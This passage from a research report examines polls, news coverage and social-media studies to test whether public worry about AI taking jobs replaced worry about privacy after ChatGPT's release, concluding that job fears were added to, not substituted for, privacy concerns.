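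The rise in job concern from 45% in 2023 to 63% does not establish a trend, because the earlier survey allowed only three choices. DSIT notes that the later survey was in its first year, and warns against comparing its results on internet use and digital skills with an older government survey that used different methods and questions. The same caution applies to comparisons with the tracker.

Another question in the survey also left out privacy. DSIT asked whether the country needed legislation for four purposes, and 71% agreed that it did to prevent AI from replacing jobs. The same share wanted laws to reduce bias, while 78% wanted them to make AI's development more transparent and 80% to make AI safer. Because data protection was not among the four purposes, these results can't show whether Britons want protection for their jobs more than for their data.

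Privacy is a common reason people give for avoiding AI. Among people in the DSIT survey who answered online and hadn't recently used generative AI, 33% cited privacy or security worries, second to a preference for doing things without AI (44%). King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, in which privacy, security and compliance was the most common reason for limiting use, at 29%. These questions favour privacy over job loss, though, because people can keep their medical history out of a chatbot by not using it, but they can't stop their employer from replacing them with one that way.

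Concern about data in general has grown since ChatGPT's release. *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that the share of consumers worried about how businesses collect and use their data rose from 60% in August 2023 to 67% in August 2025 and 71% most recently. This worry is about businesses rather than AI, so it may not contradict the view that jobs displaced privacy as the main fear. But the two worries are becoming harder to separate as businesses train AI on personal data. In 2024, 71% of respondents to the government's tracker knew little or nothing about how data is used to train AI.

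The British surveys therefore give little support to the idea that fear for jobs replaced fear for privacy. Before ChatGPT's release, the government's most prominent finding about privacy came from a question about data. Afterwards, its most prominent finding about jobs came from a question about AI that didn't offer privacy as an answer, so a person whose worries were the same in 2022 and 2023 could have contributed to both findings.

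## The same questions repeated before and after the release

A few pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans the same question about AI, work or personal data since before ChatGPT's release, and one company asks people in about thirty countries. None of them has tracked both fear for jobs and concern about privacy with the same wording over the whole period. Together, the polls still show roughly when each worry grew and whether one shrank as the other grew.

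### General concern about AI

Pew has asked six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

Pew Research Center (2026) dates the 2022 survey to 12 to 18 December, starting 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it isn't strictly a reading from before the release. But its figure is only one point above the one for 2021, so ChatGPT had no visible effect on general concern in its first two and a half weeks. The next survey began on 31 July 2023, so the whole 14-point jump took place in about seven and a half months. December 2022 is also a better starting point than 2021 because Pew dropped its 2021 description of AI from the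 later surveys.

The share of people who were equally concerned and excited fell the most between the two surveys, from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

Over those months, concern rose both among people who had heard "a lot" about AI and among people who had heard a little. Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited went from 31% to 47% in the first group and rose by 19 points to 58% in the second. The share who had heard a lot also grew by seven points, to 33%, but greater awareness doesn't by itself explain the rise in concern. People who had heard a lot were less worried than people who had heard a little, so moving from one group to the other should have lowered the total slightly.

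Newcomers to the better-informed group, who made up only about a fifth of it by August 2023, can't explain most of its change either. If they were as likely to be concerned as people who had heard only a little, they would account for about six of the 16 points. So many Americans who already knew about AI became more worried about it.

The question names no harm, however, so the rise doesn't show what people had become more worried about.

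### The fear of losing one's own job to technology

Gallup's question is much narrower. In most years, Gallup asks American workers whether they are worried that various things will happen to them personally in the near future. Since 2017, the list has included their job becoming obsolete because of technology. Gallup (2023) gives the results up to that year, and Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share who worry about this rose seven points in the past year, to 27%.

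| August of | All workers | Graduates | Workers without a degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 13% | 10% | 15% |
| 2018 | 15% | — | — |
| 2019 | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| 2021 | 15% | 8% | 22% |
| 2023 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| 2025 | 20% | — | — |
| 2026 | 27% | 25% or 29% | 29% or 25% |

The 2017 question was worded "obsolete or unnecessary", a slightly broader fear that should have led more people to say yes. The 2017 figure is still the lowest in the series, so the change of wording doesn't exaggerate the rise.

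Gallup telephoned 491 workers in 2023 and 507 in 2026. With samples this small, a change of less than about six points could be due to chance. The rises from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025 to 2026 are only slightly larger than that, and the changes between 2017 and 2021 and the dip between 2023 and 2025 are smaller. At most, the polls show a fairly flat trend until 2021, a rise by 2023 and another by 2026.

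The second step may have begun before the summer. A separate Gallup survey of workers from February 2026 also found more alarm about new technologies replacing people's jobs (Sanders, 2026, Associated Press).

Of the six job worries in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, only worry about technology rose by a statistically significant amount between 2021 and 2023. The share of workers worried about being laid off went from 18% to 20%, and the share worried about lower wages from 23% to 24%. Losing benefits such as health insurance was the most common worry in 2023 (31%), as in every earlier year.

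Gallup's older questions also show how fast such worries can grow in a crisis. Fear of being laid off rose from 15% in August 2008 to 31% in August 2009, and was 27% in the first summer of the pandemic. Fear of technology grew more slowly, but in 2026, without a pandemic, it reached the same level as fear of layoffs in 2020.

### Graduates and other workers

Almost all of the rise between 2021 and 2023 came from graduates. As the table shows, the share who were worried went from 8% to 20%. Among workers without a degree, the share hardly changed. NYSSCPA's *Poll* (2023), a report for New York accountants, puts it at 22% in 2021 and 24% in 2023. The gap between the two groups shrank from 14 points to four.

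In 2019, the fear of losing a job to technology followed the usual pattern for job insecurity, with less educated and poorer workers more worried. Gallup found that 11% of graduates and 21% of other workers were worried. Workers in households earning under $40,000 were almost four times as likely to worry as those in households earning $100,000 or more. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's research on American society, told Marketplace (2023) that workers without degrees had been the more anxious group for as long as Gallup had asked the question.

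Workers without a degree are a mixed group. In 2023, 32% of those with no education beyond high school were worried, compared with 16% of those who had been to college but not finished a degree. On these figures, graduates fall between the two. But the sample included only 78 workers with no education beyond high school, so the 32% could easily be off by ten points.

The latest figures by education come from Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a wire report in Malay. It gives 29% for graduates and 25% for others in 2026, up from 15% and 10% in 2017. At least the 2017 pair looks reversed, since it contradicts Saad and fits Gallup's overall figure less well. Graduates made up about 40% of the workers in Gallup's 2023 sample. With that mix, 10% for graduates and 15% for others average to the 13% that Gallup published for 2017, while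 the opposite order gives 12%. For 2026 both orders give 27%, so we can't tell this way which group is now more worried. Either way, the 2026 gap is four points, the same as in 2023, and both groups have become more worried since 2017.

Workers' fear of losing their jobs now varies more by age than by education. According to Astro Awani, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 feared for their jobs in August 2026, up eight points in a year, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over.

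### The expectation that AI will reduce jobs

Far more people foresee job losses when Pew asks about the whole country than report personal worry in Gallup's series. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives results by age for this question and the one about general concern.

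| Age | More concerned than excited, 2022 | 2023 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 changed most on jobs, by 12 points in two years, and they are the only group whose general concern about AI has kept rising steeply since 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, general concern fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, which is probably too much for chance, yet in 2026 they were slightly more likely than two years earlier to expect job losses. This makes it hard to believe that concern about AI is now mostly concern about jobs.

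The decline in concern among people aged 50 to 64 also explains why Pew's total has changed so little since 2023. Young people became more concerned over the same period, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Gallup and Bentley University also ask in a yearly survey whether AI will reduce the number of American jobs, but over the next ten years. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 75% thought so in the first surveys, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. Views again changed most among young adults. From 2025 to 2026, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI would reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought it would add jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

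In the same surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then went back up to 39%. People continued to expect AI to destroy jobs even as their overall opinion of it improved between 2023 and 2025.

Neither of these series began before ChatGPT's release. The closest earlier measure is the Gallup survey published in 2018, in which 73% of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. That question isn't the same, because it had no ten-year limit and asked about a net loss. Still, the percentage was the same in 2025, which would be odd if ChatGPT had introduced Americans to the idea that AI could eliminate jobs. The share of workers who think they might be among those affected does seem to have changed.

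### Concern about personal data

Pew's privacy surveys cover data in general rather than AI. *Americans to Companies* (Abril, 2019) reported that in 2019 nearly 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about how companies used the data they collected about them, and 81% felt they had little or no control over what companies collected. *How Americans View Data Privacy* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reported on a survey of 5,101 adults in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. In that survey, 81% were concerned about companies' use of their data, at most a point or two more than in 2019.

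Four in five people were already concerned, so that share had little room to rise. Pew's headline figure also combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned, so it doesn't change when someone goes from somewhat to very concerned.

Concern about the government's use of data rose from 64% in 2019 to 71% in 2023. Pew Research Center found that the increase was among Republicans, while Democrats' concern held steady. The presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat between those years, which is a more obvious explanation than chatbots.

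The share of Americans who said they had at least some understanding of the laws that protect their data also fell, from 37% in 2019 to 27% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2023). In 2023, 72% wanted more regulation of what companies could do with customers' information, about as many as in 2019.

The closest thing to a trend on AI and privacy since ChatGPT's release comes from two different Pew Research Center questions. In August 2023, 53% of Americans thought AI was doing more to hurt than help people keep their information private. In February 2026, 71% thought the growing use of AI would make their own information less secure. That share is 18 points higher, but the share who weren't sure fell by 21 points, from 37% to 16%. Among people who gave an opinion, 84% took the negative view in 2023 and 85% did in 2026. The questions differ too much to prove that opinion stayed the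 same, and the 2026 question also let people answer that AI wouldn't make much difference. But there is no sign that Americans became less worried about their data as they began to worry about jobs.

### Ipsos and the rest of the world

The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey, the AI Monitor, which has included questions on both jobs and personal data. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the survey's results from 2022 to 2025. The share of people who said that products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

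Ipsos's trend is very similar to Pew's, rising 13 points and then leveling off. Because Ipsos surveyed people around the world, whatever worried Americans in the first half of 2023 probably wasn't specific to American politics or the American job market.

The yearly figures are less comparable than they appear because the list of countries changes from year to year. For 2025, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 53% of people across 30 countries were nervous, while Stanford HAI, which added Chinese data supplied by Ipsos, reports 52%. That difference is trivial, but changing several countries at once could have a larger effect, since people in Asia and Latin America are generally keener on AI than Europeans or North Americans.

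The safest comparison uses only countries surveyed in both years. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 28 countries in both 2025 and 2026, and in 17 of them people became less likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This reversed an earlier trend, in which the average share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. People around the world had been growing both more hopeful and more nervous about AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) notes that in many cases the same people feel both.

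Ipsos asks whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. Half did in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. Stanford HAI's series on this question starts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether ChatGPT changed that trust.

Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 35% of people across 32 countries, and 22% in Britain, fear that AI will replace them in their job within five years. The item on data measures trust rather than worry, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show that people worry less about jobs than about data.

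### The two worries side by side

The table lists the repeated questions whose wording stayed the same or nearly the same. The first column gives the last result from before 2023, with its date.

| Question | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, US) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos, many countries) | 39% (2022) | 52% | 50% | 52% | — |
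| Worried technology will make own job obsolete (Gallup, US workers) | 15% (2021) | 22% | — | 20% | 27% |
| AI will reduce US jobs within 10 years (Bentley-Gallup) | — | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs within 20 years (Pew) | — | — | 64% | — | 71% |
| Concerned about companies' use of own data (Pew, US) | nearly 80% (2019) | 81% | — | — | — |
| Concerned about government's use of own data (Pew, US) | 64% (2019) | 71% | — | — | — |
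| Trust companies that use AI to protect personal data (Ipsos, many countries) | — | 50% | 47% | 48% | — |

Concern did not fall noticeably in any of the privacy series. Concern about companies held steady at a very high level, concern about the government rose, and trust in companies that use AI fell slightly. Meanwhile, workers' fear for their own jobs nearly doubled between 2021 and 2026. These trends fit people adding a fear about jobs to their fear about privacy much better than they fit people replacing one with the other. However, this report has no results from Pew's two general data questions after May 2023. Concern on those questions could have fallen since then, though that is unlikely given what Americans told Pew about AI and their personal information in 2026.

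Worry about jobs grew faster than concern about privacy, but from a much lower base. Pew asked people about their own data, and Gallup asked workers about their own jobs. In the spring and summer of 2023, 81% of adults were concerned about what companies did with their data, and 22% of workers were worried that technology would make their job obsolete. Some of this difference comes from the answer options, since Pew counted people who were only "somewhat" concerned, while Gallup made workers choose between worried and not worried. The options are unlikely to explain all of it, because most people have already lost control of some personal information and few have lost a job to a machine.

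In 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, Pew asked Americans about privacy and jobs in similar terms, which allowed a fairer comparison of the harms people expect. In February, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and in June the same share expected it to lead to fewer jobs. On each question, 10% expected little difference, while 3% expected better security and 5% expected more jobs. The privacy question was about people's own information, whereas the jobs question was about the whole country, which may have raised the share expecting job losses because people are generally gloomier about society than about themselves.

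### Dating a change and explaining it

Saad told Axios (*New office lingo*, 2023) that the introduction of ChatGPT "seems like the obvious catalyst" for workers' growing concern. The jump among graduates fits this explanation well, since ChatGPT produces the sort of text that many graduates write for a living. But Gallup did not measure this fear between August 2021 and August 2023, and 15 of those 24 months came before the release, so its data can't rule out that graduates' worry began to rise before ChatGPT.

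Pew's December 2022 survey makes a later date more likely, because general concern had not yet changed. The survey isn't conclusive, since fear for jobs and general concern don't always move together. Between 2025 and 2026, for example, Gallup's figure for fear about jobs rose by seven points, while Pew's figure for general concern rose by two.

Even if we knew exactly when concern rose, the rise could have several causes. A tracking survey has no comparison group of people who lived through 2023 without hearing about chatbots, so it can't show how much concern would have changed anyway.

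Gallup's series also covers only people in work, so a copywriter who was worried in 2023 and lost her job to a chatbot in 2024 would no longer be counted. If AI put many worried people out of work, the series would understate how widespread the fear had become.

Workers' fear for their own jobs rose as much between August 2025 and August 2026 as it had between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT was already almost three years old by August 2025, so although its release may have begun the process, something more recent must have set off the second rise.

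To get closer to a cause, researchers have to compare people rather than years. Makridis did this in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, with four waves of Gallup's surveys of American workers between 2023 and early 2026. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as people who used it only a few times a month or year. In the British tracker, by contrast, people who didn't use chatbots for work were gloomier about job opportunities. The American result may mean that using AI shows workers what it can do, or that the people who use it most are those whose work it does best, who would have good reason to be afraid even if they had never used it.

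## Online discussion and news coverage before and after the release

Newspaper articles and social media posts carry dates, and people write them without being prompted by a pollster. Researchers could therefore count how often people wrote about AI and jobs, and about AI and privacy, in the weeks before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but few have done so. Many collections of posts begin with the release, and researchers have used several that start earlier to measure people's mood, or their worries about work but not about privacy.

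### How researchers find worries in text

Most of these studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Researchers search a newspaper archive or a social media site for keywords such as "artificial intelligence" or "ChatGPT".
2. They remove duplicates, irrelevant matches and posts by bots, which are accounts that post automatically.
3. They sort the texts by subject. People can do this by reading, but for large collections researchers often use topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words they share.
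4. Another program scores each text's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative.
5. The researchers count how many texts fall under each subject, and sometimes how the numbers change from month to month.

BERTopic, a common program for topic modelling, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups similar texts into clusters and picks out the words that are common in one cluster and rare in the others. In a study of Reddit, one cluster had the words "job", "replace", "worker" and "automate", and the researchers named it "AI and Job Automation".

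The researchers also influence how finely the software divides the texts. In *ChatGPT in education*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried 50, 100 and 200 clusters, and chose 200 because using fewer put several subjects in the same cluster. Splitting a worry into several topics can lower its rank, as it can for harms on a pollster's list.

Sentiment is an even less precise measure of worry. For example, one of the negative topics Li and colleagues found was ChatGPT being at capacity when students needed help with homework.

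The number of stories about a subject can also rise while its share of coverage falls. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the monthly average of AI articles in its collection rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 132 and 60 of the 842 had been about privacy, the number of privacy stories would have tripled while their share fell from 15% to 7%.

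### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed.

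Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if at least one worker voted that it did. They tested this rule on military uses of AI, and 81% of the paragraphs it selected did express that concern. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed about four in ten of the real cases.

Articles about AI became much more common after 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and ethical concerns also grew. The view that AI would harm human work increased sharply in the last years of the period, while the view that it would make work easier or unnecessary became less common.

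The New York Times was writing more about AI and job losses at least six years before ChatGPT's release. Fast and Horvitz found that the newspaper's first article about AI harming jobs appeared in the early 1980s.

Fast and Horvitz's study can't show whether privacy got more attention than jobs, because its list of concerns didn't include privacy. They quote a 2014 article in which scientists worried that AI would displace workers, turn warfare over to robots and make "Orwellian surveillance" easier. The workers who rated the paragraphs could mark concerns about jobs and military uses but not surveillance, so worry about surveillance could affect only the optimism rating.

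Newspaper coverage also isn't a direct measure of public opinion. Fast and Horvitz compared one of their trends, the rise in fear of losing control of AI, with Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise. They didn't make the same comparison for fears about jobs.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news coverage before and after the release, cites work by Nguyen on how often news articles referred explicitly to risks from data. Nguyen found that 47% of articles centred on AI addressed risks. Data risks presumably include privacy, but that figure doesn't separate privacy from other dangers.

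### Headlines around the release

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The headlines cover June 2022 to May 2023, six months on each side of ChatGPT's release. Of these, 273 appeared before the release and 1,409 after. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods, but the positive share fell by 26% and the negative share rose by 59%.

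Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an "AI anxiety index". They use "AI anxiety" to mean the unsettling impression that AI is an alien force beyond human control, which is much broader than fear for jobs. The index combines nine features of a headline, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether the verb describes something humans do, and how few people and places the headline names. "Will ChatGPT take your job?" and "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" would both score on several of these features.

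One of the nine features is whether the headline raises a threat. Sanguinetti and Palomo had an AI model check for this by answering four questions about each headline. One was whether the headline presented AI as able to make humans obsolete and replace them. Another covered the use of AI to discriminate, kill, spread false information or steal. None was about privacy. The answers went into a single index, so a rise in the index doesn't show that headlines about lost jobs became more common.

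The index rose by 10.6% after the release. It fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers but rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo connect the regional rise with newspapers suddenly taking up a subject they had hardly covered. The Manchester Evening News, for example, ran 27 times as many AI headlines as before.

Part of the regional rise probably comes from a change in which newspapers supplied the headlines. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish newspaper with the lowest anxiety score of all ten, supplied roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before the release and about a third afterwards. This shift would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style. In four of the five regional newspapers, the index rose by 16% to 59%, less than the 61% for the group as a whole.

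The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a longer comparison, covering the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The coverage showed plenty of fascination with ChatGPT, but it was also more critical than the usual complaint about media hype would suggest. That criticism could come from stories about either job loss or privacy, so testing the common claim would require counts of both kinds of story from the same newspapers before and after the release.

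### Twitter before and after ChatGPT

Miyazaki and colleagues collected about 3.07 million English tweets that named generative AI tools, posted from January 2019 to March 2023. To see whether opinion of AI in general had changed, they also took 855,589 tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence from a random sample of tweets posted from May 2020 to April 2023. This second collection is better for comparing opinion before and after ChatGPT's release, because people were using both hashtags long before then.

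The number of people tweeting about AI was steady until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly. The average sentiment of their tweets rose briefly in late 2021 and again in early 2023 but had no lasting trend. Miyazaki and colleagues divided the tweets into six topics: business, AI models, cryptocurrency, data science, art and robotics. Sentiment changed sharply only in tweets about cryptocurrency, whose promoters had begun adding #AI to their advertisements. Before the release, typical words in the AI tweets included "data" and "technology". Afterwards they included "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange.

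Neither jobs nor privacy was among the six topics. With so few topics, the software would have had to group smaller subjects under larger ones, so people may well have been tweeting about both jobs and privacy.

Miyazaki and colleagues also looked at individual users for 60 days before and after they first mentioned a generative AI tool. These people tweeted about AI more often afterwards, but their sentiment towards it didn't change. This is some evidence that discovering ChatGPT didn't quickly make people afraid, though 60 days is a short time and people who tweet about new software are probably more enthusiastic about it than most people.

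The researchers worked out users' occupations from their profiles and compared each group's tweets about generative AI with its usual tone. People in most of the 30 occupations were more positive than usual. Illustrators were by far the most negative, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without asking. This complaint resembles objections to companies taking people's data without consent, but it also bears on jobs because the image generators compete with illustrators for commissions.

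People in occupations more exposed to AI tended to be more positive about it. The correlation was 0.71 on one survey-based measure of exposure, but without illustrators it fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Makridis found that American workers who used AI often were more likely to fear losing their jobs. This is compatible with the first finding, since a programmer can enjoy using a tool and still expect it to replace her.

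### Collections that begin with ChatGPT

Studies that start with the release can show which worry people wrote about more afterwards, but not whether concern switched from privacy to jobs. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) covers 33,912 comments from 388 Reddit communities between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. The largest of its 232 topics was whether AI could be conscious, with 1,488 comments. Job automation came tenth with 581, or 1.7% of the total, and more of those comments were negative than positive.

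No privacy topic made the top ten, so none had more than 581 comments, though several smaller privacy topics could have had more than that combined. Qi and colleagues mention that security and privacy came up repeatedly in negative comments on other subjects.

The choice of communities also affected the result. A fifth of the comments came from r/singularity, where people discuss runaway technological change and are likely to be interested in machine consciousness. In communities that weren't mainly about technology, Qi and colleagues found more interest in AI's effects on society.

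Li and colleagues collected 247,484 tweets from December 2022 to March 2023 that contained "ChatGPT" and a word such as "school" or "homework". They sorted the negative tweets into categories of concern. The five most common were cheating, harm to learning, ChatGPT's limitations, policy and social issues, and the workforce. Security and privacy was a separate category outside the top five. Tweets about the workforce increased after reports that ChatGPT had passed business and law exams, which made some people wonder what their degrees were worth.

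The order was different in posts about therapy and mental health. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Public sentiment analysis and topic modeling regarding ChatGPT in mental health*, collected 18,315 posts from the subreddit r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and August 2023, each containing a term such as "therapist" or "mental health". Data privacy was the third-largest of five topics. The smallest was about jobs, capitalism and universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone).

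| Study | What the researchers searched for | Jobs | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | Reddit comments with words related to AI | Tenth of 232 topics | No topic in the top ten |
| Li and colleagues | Tweets about ChatGPT and education | Among the five main concerns | Not among the five |
| Cai and colleagues | r/ChatGPT posts about therapy and mental health | Fifth of five topics | Third of five topics |

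The search terms partly determined how job loss and privacy ranked, because people who write about schools have reason to think about future work, while those who tell a chatbot about their depression have reason to think about who can read it.

Privacy drew more discussion than jobs, but jobs may have drawn more negative feeling. When Cai and colleagues analysed posts by sentiment, the topic about basic income and jobs appeared among the negative topics, while personal information appeared among the neutral ones. Some users said they weren't especially worried about their privacy.

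*Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the largest Chinese study here, is based on 145,219 posts from Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, collected between 30 November 2022 and 4 May 2023. It compares posts from before and after the release of GPT-4 in March. Among posts about ChatGPT and education, the negative share fell from 15% to 12.2% and the positive share rose from 2.3% to 4.4%. Among posts about exams and cheating, the negative share fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. These users did not become more negative after the more capable model was released, perhaps because schools had begun to take measures against cheating. Tian and colleagues suggest that fear of job loss and concern about privacy may lie behind negative posts about AI in general, but this is their interpretation, and the study has no comparable counts for either.

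### Posts from 2025 and 2026

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts with privacy concerns became more common over this period, while posts about basic use of ChatGPT and predictions about its future became rarer. Dai and colleagues attribute the rise in privacy concerns to people sharing more personal information and using ChatGPT for more intimate purposes.

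Only 1.6% of the posts raised privacy concerns. The share was 3.5% among posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and 0.4% among posts about ChatGPT as a companion. People attached to a chatbot may tell it a lot about themselves, so the low share among companion posts suggests that privacy concern depends on more than how much people disclose.

Job loss also has a small share of the posts in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a large study of education communities on Reddit. The topic "AI Job Displacement" has 2,304 posts, or 0.9% of the total. But this topic is about AI replacing whole professions, so the figure leaves out a good deal of personal worry about work. Posts about people's own prospects mostly fall under other topics, including one about degrees and graduate study that makes up 4.5% of the total. One student there wrote of having £90,000 of debt and no job because of AI.

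*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Google, has the widest recent collection of posts. The researchers used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 about harms from AI. Worries that grew steadily included privacy and security breaches by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and employers adopting AI before it was ready. People who worry about employers adopting AI too early aren't necessarily afraid of losing their jobs.

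Two of Rowe and colleagues' choices affect these trends. They picked the 1,000 subreddits where posts about AI harms were most common in May and June 2026, and collected earlier posts from them. The sample could therefore include communities that became worried in 2026 but might miss those that had lost interest by then, which would exaggerate growth. They also included hypothetical harms only if the writer was clearly anxious or distressed, so a calm forecast of mass unemployment didn't count, but a calm account of a data leak could.

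Other studies look only at privacy. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) reports that 43.7% of the concerns in its Reddit posts were about what data chatbot companies collect and why. The posts came from people already discussing security or privacy, so the figure can't show how common the worry was. *Privacy Concerns and ChatGPT* (Zaman, Joshi and Wu, 2025) has the same limitation, because its 426 posts and 1,900 comments were selected from three subreddits using privacy keywords.

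Zaman and colleagues found that resignation was one of the main attitudes in these discussions. People who have given up on protecting their data may stop posting about it even if they dislike the situation as much as ever, so a drop in posts may not mean that people are less concerned.

### Who posts, and why

Reddit's users are younger, more educated and more often male and American than the general population. Those who post about ChatGPT are an even narrower group, which is unlikely to include an office cleaner who has never used a chatbot or a retired person worried about her medical records.

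People also tend to post about things that are new or stir strong feelings. Dai and colleagues think people stopped discussing many everyday uses of ChatGPT because these no longer seemed worth mentioning. Posts about job loss could become rarer for the same reason, even if people remained just as afraid of it.

Bots and advertisers add posts that don't express anybody's worry. Miyazaki and colleagues checked the accounts that had tweeted most about generative AI and classed about 10% of them as bots. Removing these accounts took out 872,893 tweets and left 3.07 million. Cai and colleagues removed seven accounts that had written 3,495 posts between them. Software also misclassifies real people's posts. When Rowe and colleagues checked a sample of posts that their model had classed as about AI harms, they agreed with it in only 70% of cases, though they expected later steps to remove many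 of the errors.

### Where posts and polls agree

Neither the polls nor the posts suggest that ChatGPT's release immediately made people more negative about AI. Pew's figure for general concern had hardly moved by mid-December 2022, and sentiment on Twitter showed no lasting change by the following spring. Some narrower collections of posts did become more negative around then. Negative tweets about ChatGPT and education peaked on 28 March 2023, when technology leaders were calling for a pause in large AI experiments. In the posts about mental health, negative sentiment overtook positive sentiment in April. These dates fall within the period when Pew's measure of concern rose, but posts about education and therapy don't represent American opinion of AI as a whole.

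Open-ended polls and online posts are also similar in that many people who talk about AI mention neither jobs nor privacy. But the percentages aren't comparable. Pew's 9% for jobs and 3% for privacy in 2025 are shares of people explaining why they thought AI was risky, while the 1.7% for jobs on Reddit is a share of all comments about AI, including those about chess and computer code.

The sources differ most clearly on how people felt about AI. Twitter users were mostly positive about generative AI in early 2023, but by that summer half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited. The few months between the two findings may explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from whose views were included, since Pew also surveyed people who would never have tweeted about AI.

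## What AI researchers and software workers fear

People who build or study AI know far more about it than the general public, and many of them make a living from it. Programmers may know almost as much about it, but AI can do a growing share of their work. If ChatGPT made people fear for their jobs by showing them what AI could do, programmers should have been among the first to worry.

Both groups are hard to survey. Nobody has a complete list of AI experts or programmers from which to draw a random sample, so the results depend on whom the pollster counts as an expert and who chooses to answer.

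### Experts in 2014 and 2018

In late 2013, Pew and Elon University invited more than 12,000 people to answer eight questions about the future of the internet. Some were experts the researchers had identified over the years, and others were on mailing lists for internet scholars or Pew's own list. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Pew Research Center, 2014) reports that 1,896 people, less than 16% of those invited, answered a question about whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of these, 48% expected more jobs lost than created and 52% did not.

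Pew called this a "canvassing" because the respondents weren't a random sample. Few were AI researchers. Only 19% gave research science as their main area of interest in the internet, and 8% were technology developers or administrators. The rest included journalists, activists, lawyers and futurists.

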